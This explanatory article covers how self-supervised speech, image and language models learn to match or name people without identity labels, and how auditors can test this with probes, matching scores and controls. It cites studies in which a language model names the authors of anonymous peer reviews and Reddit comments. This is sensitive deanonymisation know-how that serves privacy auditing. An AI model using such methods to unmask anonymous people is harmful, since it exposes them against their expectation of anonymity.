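# Identification abilities that self-supervised models acquire without being trained for them

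## What it means for a model to identify someone without training for it

In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5.2 unsigned reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and asked who wrote each one. The reviews had never been public, and the model had no web access or list of candidates, but it named the right reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 reviews.

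A language model can identify who wrote a text even though it is trained mainly to predict the next word. Similarly, some models that learn from raw audio can tell speakers apart, and some that learn to find cars and animals in video can also find the same person in two shots. This matters for privacy because a model can have such an ability even if nobody wanted it to. It also makes testing harder, because a description of the training task gives little hint of which abilities to look for.

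### Training without labels

In supervised learning, people label each example, such as a recording with "speaker 12" or a photo with "dog", and the model learns to reproduce the labels. Self-supervised learning gets its labels from the data itself. The training program hides or alters part of the data, and the model has to work out something about what was there.

Self-supervised speech models are usually trained by masked prediction. The training program for HuBERT, a widely used speech model, first sorts short slices of audio into numbered clusters by how they sound. It then blanks out stretches of a recording, and the model predicts the missing cluster numbers from the sound on either side. The model is given no labels for the words or the speaker. WavLM, a later model, has a harder version of this task. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) describes how the program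 lays background noise and other speech over the audio, and the model must still predict the right cluster numbers. Telling the voices apart helps it do this, even though the task never requires it to identify a speaker. *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (2026) gives richer speaker information as the purpose of the mixing step.

Image models often use contrastive learning. The program makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it differently, and trains the model to treat them as alike and copies of different photographs as unlike. *High-Performance Self-Supervised Learning by Joint Training of Flow Matching* (2025) calls these positive and negative pairs, which are the standard terms. The only information the model gets about two pictures is whether they came from the same photograph.

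For text, the target is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, p(next token | all tokens before it), and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. The model has to predict names in the text, such as bylines and usernames, just as it predicts any other token.

All of these are generic objectives, meaning training goals that do not require the model to identify people. The term is broader than self-supervised learning because it also includes matching images to captions and retrieving objects from video, where people supplied some guidance but did not label who anyone was.

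### Representations and layers

A neural network consists of layers, each of which takes in numbers and outputs new ones. A model's representation of an input, also called an embedding, is the list of numbers it computes from that input at a given layer or at its output. In the base-size WavLM, the representation of a clip at each layer is a list of 768 numbers, after averaging over the clip's length. Some models have a final step that turns the last representation into a word, a label or a score. WavLM has no such step, so developers who want it to transcribe speech or detect emotion add a component to do this.

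How well a model's representations identify a speaker depends partly on the layer. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, trained small classifiers on WavLM's representations to pick the right speaker out of 98 Mandarin speakers. The classifiers were right about 97% of the time with the first five layers and about 76% with the last four. Guessing would be right about 1% of the time. A tester who examines only the final layer will therefore underestimate how much information about speaker identity the model contains.

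### Matching and naming

Matching means deciding whether two samples come from the same person or place, without knowing who or where. Naming means producing the name, username or place behind a single sample.

Matching requires only a way to compare representations, usually cosine similarity. For two lists of numbers a and b, this is (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and lower as they diverge. The tester sets a threshold and counts every pair above it as the same person. Tang and Groh (2026) did this with 800 pairs of real recordings in *VIPBench*. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally frequent. Chance is 50%. Four self-supervised speech models had rates between 26% and 32%, so they could match voices to some degree. They did much worse than six models trained on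 speaker labels, which had rates of 1.5% to 12%, even though Tang and Groh used speaker labels to choose the best layer for the self-supervised models.

None of these models could name anyone. WavLM's representations of two clips of the same stranger tend to be closer together than its representations of clips of two different strangers. But WavLM learned from audio without any accompanying text and outputs only numbers, so it has no names to retrieve.

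Tang and Groh cite research in which people recognise a familiar speaker from long-term memory but match unfamiliar voices by comparing acoustic features, which is considerably less accurate. For a model, the counterpart of familiarity is exposure, meaning the amount of training data by or about a person. A model can match samples from people to whom it had no exposure, but it can name them only by luck or from a clue in the sample. Accordingly, Claude Fable 5.2 named none of the reviewers whose names, shown on their own, it had rated as unknown to it.

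A model that only matches samples can still help someone put a name to one of them. For example, someone with a recording of an unknown speaker and a folder of named recordings can use the model to find the closest match in the folder and read the name on it. The name comes from the folder, but the model's comparison may be what makes the identification possible.

The terms for matching differ between fields and can mislead. Speech researchers call it "verification", while computer vision researchers call it "re-identification". Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo (2025) point out in *Emergent AI Surveillance* that "re-identification" has a broader sense in privacy research, where it covers any process that links anonymised data back to individuals. A vision paper that reports re-identification has usually shown that a model can match images of a person, not that it can name them.

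Naming tests also differ in whether they supply a list of possible answers (closed-set) or not (open-world). A naming score means little unless the reader knows which kind of test produced it, and the length of the list matters a good deal. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text fits an image. On photographs of celebrities, CLIP chose the right name 59.2% of the time from a list of 100 names and 43.3% from a list of 1,000. CLIP can only score texts it is given, so any test of its ability to name people needs a list. A language model can be tested either way. On the same 2,000 reviews, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 55.4% without a list and 76.1% when Desai and colleagues supplied the conference's public list of reviewers.

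### Degrees of "not trained for it"

People who say that nobody trained a model to identify anyone may mean quite different things, depending on how much the training data contained that could help the model identify people.

Models whose training data contained no people are at one end of the range. Nguyen and colleagues removed every person from a set of video images, trained models to retrieve objects from what was left, and then had them search for people. A network trained from scratch in this way reached a mean average precision of 78.4%, where 100% means that all images of the right person rank ahead of everything else. On low-resolution images like those from surveillance cameras, it scored only about 20%. A version that started from CLIP reached 86.8%, but CLIP's own training images included people, and it scored 68.3% before the extra training, so only the network trained from scratch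 belongs at this end of the range.

Models that learned from people's voices or pictures without identity labels are further along. HuBERT and WavLM, for example, learned from recordings of speakers whose identities were not labeled in the training task.

In the weakest sense of "not trained for it", names appear in the data next to the people they belong to, in captions, bylines or usernames, but the training objective doesn't require the model to produce them. This is the only one of the three senses in which it is reasonable to expect a model to name people.

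| Model | People in the training data | Names beside them | Guidance from people | Self-supervised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, WavLM | Yes, as voices | No | None | Strictly |
| Object-retrieval network trained from scratch without people | No | No | Labels for which images show the same object | No |
| CLIP | Yes | Yes, in some captions | Captions written for other purposes | Loosely |
| Language model before fine-tuning | Yes, as writers and subjects | Yes, in bylines and usernames | None | Strictly |
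| Chat model | The same | The same | Example answers and ratings, added later | First stage only |

CLIP is the most disputed case. It is trained to predict which of the N × N possible pairings in a batch of N images and N captions are real. This task doesn't require it to say who is in a picture, but when a caption contains an actor's name, linking the name to the face makes the correct pairing easier to predict. OpenAI's data collection made such captions more likely because the search terms included the titles of frequently visited Wikipedia articles, many of which are people's names.

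Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) showed in *Does CLIP Know My Face?* that CLIP models learn to identify people from names in their training captions, and that very few captioned photographs can be enough. They started from a dataset whose makers had replaced names in the captions with general words such as "actor", added captioned photographs of 100 celebrities, left out another 100, and trained CLIP models on the result. Each model then chose among 1,000 names for each person, given up to 30 photographs and 21 phrasings of the caption. A person counted as recognised if the model chose the right name for at least one phrasing. With 75 training photographs per person, the models recognised over 95% of the people in the data and under 2% of those left out. With a single training photograph each, one of the models still recognised 24.9%.

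Researchers differ on whether to call CLIP self-supervised. Radford and colleagues call its training "natural language supervision", and note that earlier papers on learning from images paired with text had called the approach unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised. *Bridging Brain with Foundation Models through Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) uses the term loosely, counting learning from paired inputs of different kinds, such as an image and its caption, as a form of contrastive learning and so as self-supervised. Under a strict definition, the target has to come from the data without anyone having described it. HuBERT, WavLM and next-word prediction meet that definition, but CLIP does not. Neither does Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on web audio with transcripts, which Tang and Groh list separately as weakly supervised. The strict definition is safer for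 an auditor because captions can contain names.

Object-retrieval models are further from self-supervision because they are trained on labels that mark which images show the same car or the same dog. This training deliberately teaches them to match objects. If the labelled objects include people, the model is being trained to match people, whatever its developer calls it. If people are excluded, we still need to explain why a skill learned on objects carries over to them.

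Developers of chat models first train them to predict the next word, then fine-tune them on example answers and on ratings of the model's own replies. *Machine Learning* (2025), a textbook, describes this general pattern of self-supervised pretraining followed by supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may teach a model to answer questions about authorship or to decline them, and outsiders can seldom check which examples were used. It is therefore usually reasonable to guess that a commercial chat model was not trained to identify people in the first stage, but whether it was trained to do so during fine-tuning is an open question.

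### Present in the model, or used by it

This phenomenon is usually called overlearning. Song and Shmatikov (2019) introduced the term in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* for models that learn to recognise sensitive attributes that are not part of their training objective. Their models were supervised classifiers, so the term is not limited to self-supervised models.

One of those classifiers also shows why an audit must check separately whether a model contains identifying information and whether it will use that information. In normal operation, the classifier labelled faces only as one of two genders, so it never identified anyone. Yet Song and Shmatikov could read the correct identity from its last layer for about a third of the faces, compared with 1.4% by guessing.

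The gap is harder to see with a chat model, because whether it uses an ability it has depends on how one asks. Desai and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5.2 on comments from Reddit accounts that it rated as only a little familiar. With no change to the model itself, it named the right username for 8% of comments at its lowest reasoning setting and 38% at its highest. Elicitation means using prompting, reasoning effort, tools or light training to bring out an ability a model already has, and a test with too little elicitation will miss abilities the model has.

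If a model names people correctly more often than luck or clues in the sample can explain, it contains identifying information and uses it. If it gives wrong names or refuses, that shows only how it behaves under the conditions tested, and it may still contain the information. Anyone who receives the model's weights or representations can train a classifier on them, as Song and Shmatikov did, so for that kind of release it matters whether the information is present. A company that sells only text answers has more reason to ask whether the model uses the information under any prompt its customers might try.

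## Why generic training teaches models to tell people and places apart

A voice changes little over the course of a recording, a writer's habits usually last for a whole document, and every corner of a photograph shows the same place. If a model has to predict one part of an input from another, it helps to infer these lasting facts, even though identifying them is not part of the task. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) uses the term "slow features" for properties that span many time steps, and presents a training method designed to find them. Its examples include phonemes (the basic sounds of a language), intonation and objects, most of which do not last as long as identity.

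### Filling gaps in speech

When training blanks out a vowel in a recording, the sounds on either side may show which vowel it was. But HuBERT's clusters depend on how a slice sounds, so the same vowel can fall into one cluster when the speaker has a deep voice and another when the voice is high. If both clusters are equally common for that vowel, a model that infers only the vowel can do no better than give each a probability of one half. A model that also infers the kind of voice from the rest of the recording can put nearly all the probability on the right cluster, which lowers the loss by about one bit for each blanked-out slice. Training strengthens whatever lowers the loss, so the model learns to include information about the voice in its representation of the blanked-out slices.

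Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave a similar explanation in *ContentVec*, which describes a version of HuBERT meant to contain less speaker information. They removed most of this information from the prediction targets, but some remained, and the model's representations had to contain it to predict those targets. One of their remedies was to feed a separate description of the voice into the last stage of prediction, so that the representations would not need to contain one.

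The effect is easier to see in a model that predicts the audio itself. In *An Unsupervised Autoregressive Model for Speech Representation Learning*, Chung, Hsu and colleagues (2019) trained a model to predict the spectrum of a slice of sound n steps ahead. Training minimized the sum of |x(i+n) − y(i)|, where x(i+n) is the true spectrum and y(i) is the prediction. Such a model can safely discard only what all the training recordings share, and the voice differs between recordings. They trained it on audiobooks read by 921 people and tested it on a different collection of speech, comparing only speakers of the same sex. Its best equal error rate was 3.4%, against 6.6% for i-vectors, an established speaker-recognition technique. Both methods used speaker labels to fit the final comparison step.

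The targets do not have to depend on the voice, though. In *Why does Self-Supervised Learning for Speech Recognition Benefit Speaker Recognition?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2022) replaced HuBERT's cluster numbers with phonemes, which give no direct information about the speaker. After fine-tuning on speaker labels, the model had an equal error rate of 0.87%, compared with 0.84% for ordinary HuBERT. A model with the same architecture and the same 960 hours of audio, but trained to transcribe speech without masked prediction, had an error rate of 1.16%, worse than the 1.01% from hand-designed audio features. Chen and colleagues concluded that masked prediction matters more than the choice of target. Filling gaps may force a model to interpret the remaining audio more thoroughly, which includes adjusting for the voice, but they did not test this. Because they fine-tuned every model on speaker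 labels, the error rates measure how good a starting point each model was, not how well it could tell speakers apart before fine-tuning.

Training may also weaken a model's representation of a voice because the voice stays the same throughout a recording. HuBERT is trained in rounds, and each new model predicts clusters made from the previous model's representations. *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (Huo and Dunbar, 2025) measured how strongly each layer's representations correlated with speaker identity over three rounds. In the first round, the correlation was highest in the final layers. In those layers, it fell in the second round and again in the third, while the correlation with words rose. Switching to the contrastive objective of wav2vec 2.0, another speech model, made no comparable difference.

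Huo and Dunbar suggest two causes. The first targets come from audio features designed to separate speech sounds from the speaker, and later rounds build on what those targets capture. Each training recording also contains only one speaker, so the model never has to compare voices. WavLM's training mixes in other speech, so that model does have to compare them. When both models were trained on the same 960 hours of audio, Chen and colleagues found an equal error rate of 0.78% for WavLM and 0.84% for HuBERT, although the noise added to WavLM's training audio may account for some of the gain.

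### Picking out the true pair

Contrastive training often has the model pick the true match (the positive) from a set of candidates that also includes several wrong ones (the negatives). The model gives each candidate a score s, and the loss is −log₂(e^s(positive) / Σ e^s), where the sum is over all candidates. Suppose the model is given part of a recording and has to pick the real continuation from eight clips, each from a different speaker. If it guesses, giving every clip the same score, the loss is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A model that recognises the voice perfectly can bring the loss close to zero without understanding any of the words.

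van den Oord and colleagues trained a speech model with a loss of this kind, drawing negatives from a mix of speakers. A simple classifier then picked the right speaker out of 251 from the model's representations 97.4% of the time, compared with 17.6% from standard audio features. The same 251 people had supplied the training audio, however, so this result does not show that the model could tell strangers apart.

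If all eight clips come from the same speaker, recognising the voice does not help the model choose among them. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) shows more generally that when a feature is the same in the positive and the negatives, the model has to use other features to tell them apart. For the same reason, Chung and colleagues expected negatives from the same recording to teach a model about speech sounds rather than speakers.

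A feature can remain in a model's representation even if it does not itself distinguish the positive from the negatives. *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces* (2023) examined two contrastive models trained with negatives from the same speaker as the positive. Both still encoded speaker information, in directions separate from those for speech sounds. The loss does not penalise keeping this information, and it may help the model interpret the sounds. An auditor therefore cannot infer that a model is unable to match voices from the fact that it was trained with same-speaker negatives.

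With photographs, a model has more ways to match two crops without learning identity. The crops may share a face, a jacket, a street and the same afternoon light, and any of these could be enough. *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024), a study of training on images and captions, found that contrastive loss mainly teaches the features that are easiest to detect and sufficient for the match, while suppressing others. A model may therefore learn the street and neglect the face. If two photographs of the same person land in one batch, they count as a negative pair and training pushes their representations apart, but this seldom happens when the program draws its batches from millions of images.

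Video makes identity a more useful cue. *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (2020) lists several ways to make positive pairs without labels, including taking two frames from the same video. The pose and lighting may change between the frames while the face and clothes stay the same. *Neural Predictive Coding using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) applied the same idea to audio in order to learn speaker characteristics without labels. It treated neighbouring segments of audio as a match and segments from two random recordings as a mismatch, because neighbouring segments usually share a speaker and random ones rarely do. A developer who chose the same pairs for another purpose would train much the same ability.

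### Predicting the next word

For text, a small calculation shows how much a model can gain by working out who is writing. Suppose that a collection contains equally many texts by two authors. Author A uses a certain word with probability 0.02 and author B with probability 0.0005, independently at each position. A model that ignores the author has to blend the two, and gives the word a probability of (0.02 + 0.0005) / 2 = 0.01025 every time. Compared with a model that knows the author, its average extra loss per word is:

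- on A's texts, 0.02 × log₂(0.02 / 0.01025) + 0.98 × log₂(0.98 / 0.98975) ≈ 0.0053 bits
- on B's texts, 0.0005 × log₂(0.0005 / 0.01025) + 0.9995 × log₂(0.9995 / 0.98975) ≈ 0.0120 bits

The average of the two is about 0.0086 bits per word, or 8.6 bits over 1,000 words.

A model could start with even odds between A and B and update them after each word. A single use of the word multiplies the odds of A over B by 40, and 100 words without it multiply the odds of B over A by about seven. This model gives a whole text the probability ½P(text | A) + ½P(text | B), which is at least half of what a model given the author's identity would assign. Since −log₂ ½ = 1, its extra loss is at most 1 bit in total, however long the text is. Over 1,000 words, it saves at least 7.6 bits on average.

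With N equally likely authors, the limit is log₂ N bits, about 20 for a million authors. Real writers differ in many words and habits, so the savings can quickly exceed this. The same arithmetic applies to a writer's home town, if people there use some words more than people elsewhere.

The calculation shows what a model could gain from learning this, but it doesn't show that training makes the model learn it. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) confirms that the gain exists in real prose. Each model was trained on a single author and predicted that author's other writing better than the other models did, even when only function words such as "the" and "of" were left.

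Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) showed in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* that general language models use such differences. They had a model paraphrase each text in a neutral style. They gave a language model one text with its paraphrase as an example, followed by the paraphrase of a second text, and measured the probability it gave to the second text's original wording. The second text's paraphrase supplied the subject matter, so the example mainly added information about style. An example by the same author tended to raise the probability. The researchers could pick the most likely author from a list by comparing these probabilities, without training the model on authorship.

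Labelling documents with their source during training should help a model little if it can infer the source itself, because the calculation limits the benefit to log₂ N bits per document. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested such labels on artificial languages, where hidden properties determined which grammar rules produced each text. Labelling these properties did not lower the training loss, and it left the model worse at inferring them from a short text, which suggests that models learn this kind of inference better without labels. Labels may still make training faster. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports a speedup of up to 33% from adding web addresses to documents, but describes the mechanism as unknown.

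To predict words well, a model needs only a description of the writer's habits, not the writer's name, and that description may be enough to match two texts. The model can learn names from texts that contain them, such as signed letters or forum posts, because it can predict the signature better if it has linked the name to the style and subject of the preceding text. CLIP can link a skyline to a city through captions, just as it links a face to a name.

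### Identity in models trained for something else

In the mechanisms described so far, identity helps with the training task. Song and Shmatikov showed that models can also learn identity when it seems irrelevant to the task. Earlier researchers had studied how features carry over between closely related tasks, but Song and Shmatikov chose pairs of tasks that had little to do with each other. They trained a network on one task, ran new inputs through it, and recorded the representations from its last layer before the output. They then used examples with known identities or other attributes to train a second, small network to predict the attribute from these representations alone.

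| What the model learned to predict | What the second network read | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, from a face | Which of 500 people | 33.65% | 1.42% |
| Gender, from a face (another dataset) | Race | 62.18% | 42.52% |
| Age of the writer, from a tweet | Which of 151 users | 38.46% | 6.93% |
| Score, from a Yelp review | Which of 137 users | 33.09% | 15.88% |
| Indoors or outdoors, from a photograph | Type of scene | 31.03% | 1.37% |

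Guessing here means always choosing the most common answer. Gender explains very little of the first result, because someone who knew only the gender of each face and always named the most common man or woman would be right at most 2.84% of the time. The last row covers kinds of place rather than particular places, so it is only indirect evidence about recognising a location.

Song and Shmatikov also trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race. When they applied these models to faces of four races, the second network could infer race from their features with an accuracy of 60.8% to 62.0%, almost the same as when the training images included all four races. Features learned from one race were thus enough to reveal differences between races. This may also explain why Nguyen and colleagues' object-retrieval network could match people after training on images without people. Telling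 two similar cars apart depends on small differences in colour, texture and shape, and people's clothes and bags differ in these ways too.

To find where such features arise, Song and Shmatikov compared the layers of a model trained on gender with those of a model trained on identity. The lower layers, nearest the input, became very similar early in training. In the dataset of 500 people, even the higher layers were similar. This overlap may be why their attempts to remove sensitive information often also harmed the original task.

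One suggested cause is varied training data. A gender classifier trained on 500 people moved further from its random starting point than one trained on 50 people, even though both saw the same number of images. This fits the idea that more varied data leads to more general features but does not prove it, because the study did not compare how well the two models identified people.

Results from supervised models cannot show how strong the effect is in self-supervised ones. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) found a similar order of events in HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. They trained probes (small classifiers or predictors that read information from a frozen model) at many points during the models' training. The probes could read the pitch of a voice from the lowest layers almost from the start,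 even for speakers who were not in the probes' training data, while the ability to tell phonemes apart developed much later. The study did not test speaker identity, and pitch is only one part of what makes a voice recognisable.

Models retain some kinds of information better than others. Panwar, Tater and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Overlearning through Disentangled Representations by Suppressing Unknown Tasks*, trained a network to recognise simple shapes in generated images. From its features, they could read the shape's position with 99.98% accuracy and its size with 97.29%, but its colour with only 51.25%. Guessing among the seven colours would give about 14%. They attribute the low figure for colour to its being independent of shape, but position was just as independent in their images and was almost perfectly readable. It seems more likely that the network needed to find edges,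 which also reveal a shape's position and size. Testers therefore have to measure each ability separately.

### General features and stored associations

A model can identify people by two routes. General features are properties such as pitch, face shape or sentence rhythm that differ between people, including people the model has never encountered. Stored associations link a name to a particular style, face or place. General features are enough for matching, while naming usually takes a stored association as well. The two routes lead to different predictions:

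| Condition | General features | Stored associations |
|---|---|---|
| The person is absent from the training data | Matching still works | Naming fails, apart from luck or clues |
| More training data about one person | Little change for that person | That person becomes easier to name |
| More variety of people in training | Better matching, even of strangers | Names only for the people added |
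| A larger model | Better matching, even of strangers | More names, including obscure ones |

Several experiments support the prediction about strangers. Chung and colleagues' model, for example, could distinguish speakers in a collection it had not trained on. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (Gubian, Krehan and colleagues, 2025) compared speech models trained on four languages. Speech sounds and tones were slightly easier to decode from a model's later layers when the speech was in its training language, but speaker identity was not.

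The effect also extends to chimpanzees. *Self-supervised Learning on Camera Trap Footage Yields a Strong Universal Face Embedder* (2025) describes a model trained on chimpanzee footage without identity labels. On chimpanzees from another site, it scored 74.6 in re-identification, compared with 56.7 for the best of three models trained with identity labels. On a second dataset, it scored 35.7 and the same comparison model scored 49.4.

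Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the Inner Music*, observed both routes in one experiment. They showed language models single sentences of 20 to 50 words by 27 novelists and asked for the author. Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, named Charles Dickens correctly for 88% of his sentences, but Marie Corelli, a popular Victorian novelist who is now much less famous, for only 1.3% of hers. Its accuracy rose with the length of an author's Wikipedia page, as expected if it relied on stored associations. Another model, Flan-T5 XL, named the right author for only one sentence in the whole test set. After fine-tuning on labelled sentences from two novels by each author, it correctly attributed sentences from a third novel about 6.5 times as often as guessing would. Despite having almost no stored names to draw on, it had learned something about each author's style that carried over to another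 book.

A model that correctly names a passage's author may not have memorised the passage. Hicke and Mimno inferred memorisation when the original Llama model gave correct names, because they thought it unlikely to know every author's style. That may be true of their model, but Claude Fable 5.2 could not have memorised the unpublished peer reviews that Desai and colleagues gave it. To name their authors, it presumably had to recognise a style or a set of interests and link it to a name. It would then have used both routes, and the association would be with the writer rather than with any one text.

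Matching tends to improve with larger models and more training data, though not on every test. Chen and colleagues measured an equal error rate of 0.74% with the base version of WavLM and 0.51% with the large one. Training HuBERT on 94,000 hours of audio instead of 960 lowered its rate from 0.84% to 0.73% on their main test, but made no difference on the hardest one. For texts, Miralles-González and colleagues compared Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Accuracy rose with size from 72% to 89% on one set of fiction and from 44% to 71% on another, but did not rise on a set of corporate emails, perhaps because the data was messy. *Measuring Gender Representation in Animated Films* (2026) reports that larger versions of DINOv2, a self-supervised image model, were generally better at recognising film characters, although the models were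 also trained further on characters' faces.

There is less evidence about how naming changes with model size. Desai and colleagues found that models are rapidly getting better at naming authors, but they tested closed commercial models, and the newer ones may differ from the older ones in training data and reasoning as well as size.

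## Designing the test: tasks, scores and controls

Someone testing a model for an identification ability has to choose a claim, a kind of access to the model, the people and samples, a score, and the controls, in that order.

### The claim and the access

A claim such as "this model recognises people" is too vague to test because it could mean matching people or naming them. A testable claim specifies the task, the people and the conditions. For example, one could claim that the model's representations are more reliable than voice pitch for telling whether two phone recordings made on different days are of the same speaker.

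A tester with access to a model's weights or representations can check what information the model contains, while text answers show only what it uses. Some services also return the probability of each possible answer, which can reveal more than the answer itself. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TS-SP*, asked audio language models whether two clips had the same speaker, and scored each pair as log P(Yes) − log P(No). One model, Qwen2-Audio, answered yes to every pair. Half of the pairs had the same speaker, so its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. But its scores tended to be higher for same-speaker pairs, and a better threshold would have cut its error rate to about 33%.

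The simplest test of representations is cosine matching. It needs no training, so a result better than chance shows that anyone with the model could immediately use it to match people. A poor result is less informative, because identity may affect only a few of the hundreds of numbers in a representation, while the words or the scenery affect most of them and dominate the comparison.

Nearest-neighbour retrieval uses the same similarities to rank the samples in a collection (the gallery) against one query. This is closer to how someone would search for a person, but the result applies only to galleries of similar size and difficulty.

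A linear probe gives each person k the score w_k · h + b_k, where h is the sample's representation, and picks the person with the highest score. Training on labelled samples sets the weights w_k and the constants b_k. If the probe succeeds on new samples, a weighted sum is enough to identify these people. The probe can't identify anyone outside its training labels, so testing on strangers requires a matching task.

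The tester can also compress the representations first, keeping only the directions in which they vary most. When Zhou and colleagues cut WavLM's representations from 768 numbers to 32, a probe still picked the right speaker 95.8% of the time at the lowest layer but only 62.7% at the last.

A nonlinear probe has at least one hidden layer, so it can combine features in ways a weighted sum cannot. It may detect information that a linear probe misses, and this can change which model looks better. *S-JEPA* (2026) introduces a speech model of that name and compares it with WavLM on recognising speech sounds. A linear probe was more accurate with WavLM (86.1% against 82.8%), but a nonlinear probe was slightly more accurate with S-JEPA (88.0% against 87.5%). Tanibata and colleagues also used both kinds of probe on speech sounds. At each of the three points in training that they compared, the layer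 that worked best for the linear probe also worked best for the nonlinear one, so the pattern is unlikely to have come from the power of the probe.

If every probe fails, the tester has shown only that these probes, with this much training data, could not extract the identity.

### People and samples

A naming test should include people with a wide range of exposure. Testing only famous people will overstate the risk to everyone else, and even a capable model will score close to zero if everyone in the test is unknown. Developers rarely let outsiders search their training data, but a tester can estimate exposure from the model's own familiarity ratings, as Desai and colleagues did. For Reddit accounts, these ratings predicted success better than the number of recent posts did. When an account that Claude Opus 5.5 had identified was compared with one it had not, the identified account had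 the higher rating about 89% of the time, while the number of posts ranked the pair correctly 78% of the time.

The number of people often matters more than the number of samples. One of the collections in that study contained 266 ordinary peer reviews by six volunteers, but the two most senior wrote 174 of them. Opus 5.5 identified those two from 66% of their reviews and the other four from 23% of theirs, so an average over all the reviews mostly reflects the results for two people. It helps to report the share of people the model identified at least once, which was 26% of the 860 Reddit users for Claude Fable 5.2.

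In a matching test, the different-person pairs determine how hard the task is. Telling a man's voice from a woman's is easy and is weak evidence that a model can identify individuals. On a standard list of pairs, Li and colleagues measured an equal error rate of 32.0% for the audio model Qwen2.5-Omni. The rate rose to 44.7% on a list in which both speakers in each pair have the same sex and nationality.

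Ethics review should come before any data collection, because a successful test may expose someone who expected to stay anonymous. The University of Maryland's review board approved the study of conference reviews. Only one of the researchers, who had helped chair the conference, handled the reviews. He sent the models the text without names or other identifying data, scored the answers locally, and published only totals. The team also used services whose terms rule out training on customers' inputs, which protects the writers and keeps the texts usable for later tests.

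Review boards vary in how they treat such work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests commercial face recognition, and its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) reports that NIST's research protections office did not class the project as human subjects research. Such a finding does not settle whether data protection law allows a test. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, has stricter rules for biometric data used to identify a person.

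The cleanest way to protect privacy is to use samples from volunteers who consent, though volunteers may be more prominent, or less worried about exposure, than the people most at risk. A matching test can also replace names with codes, but a naming test needs an answer key, which the tester should store apart from the samples.

### Scores for matching and retrieval

Suppose a model gives five same-speaker pairs the cosine similarities 0.91, 0.84, 0.78, 0.66 and 0.52, and five different-speaker pairs 0.71, 0.58, 0.45, 0.33 and 0.20. The number of errors depends on the threshold.

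| Threshold | Missed matches | False matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.60 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.75 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

The two error rates are equal at a threshold of 0.60, so the equal error rate (EER) is 20%. In real data, the rates may not be exactly equal at any threshold, in which case testers interpolate.

The EER is convenient for comparing models, but a system that wrongly matched one stranger in five would be useless for most purposes. The true match rate at a fixed false match rate is a more practical score. The tester sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of different-person pairs pass, such as 0.1%, and reports the share of same-person pairs that pass. In the example, the true match rate is 60% at a false match rate of zero. Patrick Grother, who runs NIST's face recognition tests, explains in Route Fifty's *How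 NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that a single percentage cannot describe a system's accuracy, because both kinds of error matter.

Measuring a low error rate takes many pairs. If n independent different-person pairs produce no false matches, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, so showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs. NIST's *Ongoing MINEX Evaluation Results* used 125,000 same-person fingerprint comparisons to measure missed matches at a false match rate of 1%. Pairs that share a person are not independent, so adding people helps more than making more pairs from the same people.

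The usual score for retrieval is mean average precision (mAP). At each rank where the right person appears, the tester calculates the share of results so far that show that person. Averaging these shares gives the average precision for one query, and mAP is the mean over all queries. If the gallery contains two images of the right person and they rank first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 75%. Rank-1 accuracy, which depends only on the top result, would be 100%.

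To test whether a model can identify places, a tester has to decide how close an answer must be to count as correct. A retrieval test often counts a query as correct if at least one of the top K images was taken within 25 metres of the right spot, and reports the share of correct queries as recall at K. For a model that gives an address or coordinates, the tester can report the share of guesses within 1 km, 25 km and 200 km. These scores mean little without the distance, because a guess that is 20 km off may name the right city but is too far off to locate a house.

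### When true matches are rare

A model that does well on pairs can still produce mostly false matches in a search. Suppose its true match rate is 95%, its false match rate is 0.1%, and someone uses it to compare a photograph with a gallery of 100,000 people, including the right one. On average, the search will return 0.95 true matches and about 100 false ones (99,999 × 0.001), so fewer than 1 in 100 of the people it flags will be the right person. The search may still help someone identify that person, because it cuts 100,000 candidates to about 100, and a second clue could rule out the others.

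NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the probability that a search produces at least one false match as 1 − (1 − f)^N, where f is the false match rate and N is the size of the gallery. This is close to N × f when that product is far below 1. In the example the product is 100, so a false match is almost certain. The model would need a false match rate of one in a million to limit false matches to about a tenth of searches. The formula assumes that the system compares the photograph with each person separately and applies a threshold, which most but not all face search systems do. The false match rate also varies with age, sex and origin, so the result depends on who is in the gallery.

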